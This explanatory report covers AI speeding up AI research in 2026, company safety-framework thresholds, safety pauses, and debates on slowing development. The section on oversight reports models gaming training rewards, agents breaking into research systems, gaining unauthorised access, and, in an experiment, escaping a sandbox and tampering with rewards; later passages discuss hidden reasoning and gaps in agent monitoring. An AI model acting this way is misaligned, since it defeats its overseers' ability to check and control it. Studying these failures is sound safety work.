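The work that AI speeds up least is deciding what to do. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal part of what its researchers' agents wrote. Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive direction. A model that could see how each session ended judged whether the researcher's or the tested model's next step was better. It preferred the step from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the step from its best model of April 2026 in 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the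 researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

Agents do much better when people set the goal and decide how to score it. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, much as some evolved harnesses failed to help on new benchmarks.

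### The thresholds in company safety frameworks

Frontier companies publish frameworks that set capability thresholds and describe what happens when a model crosses one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026. The table gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025, and either company may have revised its framework since.

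| Framework | Threshold for AI research | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | Stronger security, monitoring and alignment testing, outside review of its risk report, and delay in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
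| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security roughly at level 3 of the five defined by the research organisation RAND, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
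| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with security roughly at level 4 |

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This seems close to the High threshold, although an agent that often needs help may be less useful than a mid-career engineer.

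The companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, mainly by testing it, but the tests are becoming less conclusive. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold, and described the assessments as more subjective than it would like. Its finding that month rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the finding. The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

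Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis of the company's report. It was less confident this time because its best tests no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers, and reported that METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

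### What counts as doubling the pace

Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in that year. That would normally take three years, so research on algorithms must run three times as fast.

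In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's newest models, argues that given this estimate, the company could not confidently say it was below its threshold. If METR's factor describes research on algorithms, then in the example above a factor of 1.9 is below the threshold and a factor of 3 just reaches it. The estimate also concerned a stronger internal model than the one Anthropic was releasing, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close. His objection therefore casts more doubt on Anthropic's confidence than on its conclusion that it was below the threshold.

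A July revision makes the threshold harder to cross. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic acceleration. This is a reasonable definition of acceleration but a poor measure of how much oversight the company needs, because AI could be doing nearly all the research, and people could be struggling to check it, without any change in the overall pace.

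### When the frameworks require a delay

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with narrower commitments, which apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model above its AI research threshold. While it has a clear lead, Anthropic will delay development if needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if needed when all competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

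Neither commitment covers a close race with a competitor whose safeguards are poor. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stopped in that situation, the least careful one would set the pace of AI development. Under the policy, Anthropic would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, adds legal duties that extend to models a company uses only internally. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or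 on another reasonable schedule, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no threshold for AI research and no point at which a company must stop, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

### When oversight slowed the work

Both companies interrupted capability work for safety reasons in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several cases.

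| When | What the company did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task properly |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | It was producing new tasks faster than it could check them |
| From April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
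| July to August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Its agents had broken into its own research systems and Hugging Face's |
| Summer | Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests |

The April freeze is the clearest example of oversight failing to keep up with production. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the training tasks in use. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

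To find out how much flawed tasks matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It did these things more than it had before this training, and more than Anthropic's publicly available models did. The experiment is good evidence that the month was well spent, although its share of flawed tasks was far higher than in an ordinary training run.

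Restricting one model may do little to slow a company down. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Training other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so by OpenAI's figures the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction still kept Astra off less secure systems.

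### Decisions to go ahead with known gaps

Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning while it was still fixing the checks on its training tasks, but it kept the riskiest tasks paused until someone could review them or a better automated check was ready. It acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. It also acknowledges that some flaws escape detection.

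OpenAI intends to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI is going ahead because it believes an automated researcher could also work on safety.

Restricting a model's release does not necessarily slow the development of its successors, because the company can still use the model internally to help build them. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic planned in August not to release a model that appeared stronger than Mythos and to keep it for internal use, but was not slowing development broadly.

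When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it also added safeguards against outsiders using the model to develop other frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying it was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for this purpose (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards may slow Anthropic's competitors, but they don't slow AI-assisted development inside Anthropic, where researchers have the strongest models.

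### The case for letting confidence in safety set the pace

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the current speed of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he argues that companies should scale up their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, describes this as moving as quickly as that confidence permits, which makes Pachocki's position sound more like an argument for speed than it is. He believes no company has solved alignment (getting AI to act according to human intentions and values) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

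He still wants to continue because people will need powerful AI to defend computer systems against other AI, and because safety methods have often come from progress in AI itself. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after models learned to reason in writing. He therefore wants automated research to concentrate on safety, with voluntary slowdowns until governments or independent auditors can enforce shared standards.

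Confidence is hard to measure. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' reasoning, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations. A company under competitive pressure could also persuade itself that it is confident enough. His proposed standards would make that less likely, but they do not exist yet.

### The case for a coordinated slowdown

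Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown in AI development would probably be good because it would give society and safety research time to catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By August it was calling for the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a mechanism for such a verifiable slowdown, and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter asking for greater coordination. Gizmodo reports that in June Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported international oversight of the pace of AI.

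Anthropic believes that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve little because another company would take the lead. A joint pause would need several companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

This plan depends on verification, which Anthropic admits is hard. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could gain the lead. OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that if an agreement covered only the most advanced models, companies could move the computing power to other models. Inspectors would therefore have to track a company's total computing power and how it was used.

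### Whether researchers should stay

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers. One argument for leaving is that skilled researchers help a company move faster even if they joined to make it safer. Those who leave can also criticise the company more freely.

This works only if departures slow the company more than they weaken its safety work. As agents take over more coding and experiments, losing one researcher may slow a company less. But people still decide which results to trust and whether to pause, and after a departure those decisions would pass to colleagues who may care less about safety. Neither side can easily show which effect is larger.

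Jeff Clune, a co-author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, has chosen to keep building self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he respects those who refuse to do this work but feels compelled to help it go well. He and colleagues at his company, Recursive, have developed methods that automatically search for a model's weaknesses, and he expects such methods to make AI development safer. That requires the search to find dangerous behaviour at least as fast as the self-improvement loop produces it, and the April freeze shows that automated checks can fall behind.

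### Reasons to doubt that the loop will accelerate

Anthropic thinks it unlikely, but possible, that AI will keep helping with research without making progress ever faster. It describes two ways this could happen. Choosing good research problems might depend on an ability that more computing power and data cannot provide, or shortages of chips or electricity could limit the number of experiments. Pachocki's view that better algorithms tend to come from access to more computing power gives the second explanation some support, since a thousand automated researchers would still have to share the same machines.

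The disagreement is about whether AI speeds up research by more than the amount of research needed grows. Suppose each generation of models requires $d$ times as much research as the last, while better AI makes that research $s$ times as fast as before. Each generation then takes $d/s$ times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, $d$ is 1.5 and $s$ is 2, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. If $s$ is only 1.2, they take 15 months and almost 19, even though the AI improves each time.

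Acceleration therefore requires the speed-up from AI to keep growing faster than the difficulty of the research. METR's factor of 1.9 compares research with and without AI at one moment, so it does not show whether this is happening. People who doubt that research will accelerate, however, have to assume that at least one bottleneck will hold. Human judgement looks less likely to hold than it did a year ago, because models have become better at choosing next steps. Computing power is more likely to hold, although AI could loosen that limit too by designing more efficient experiments.
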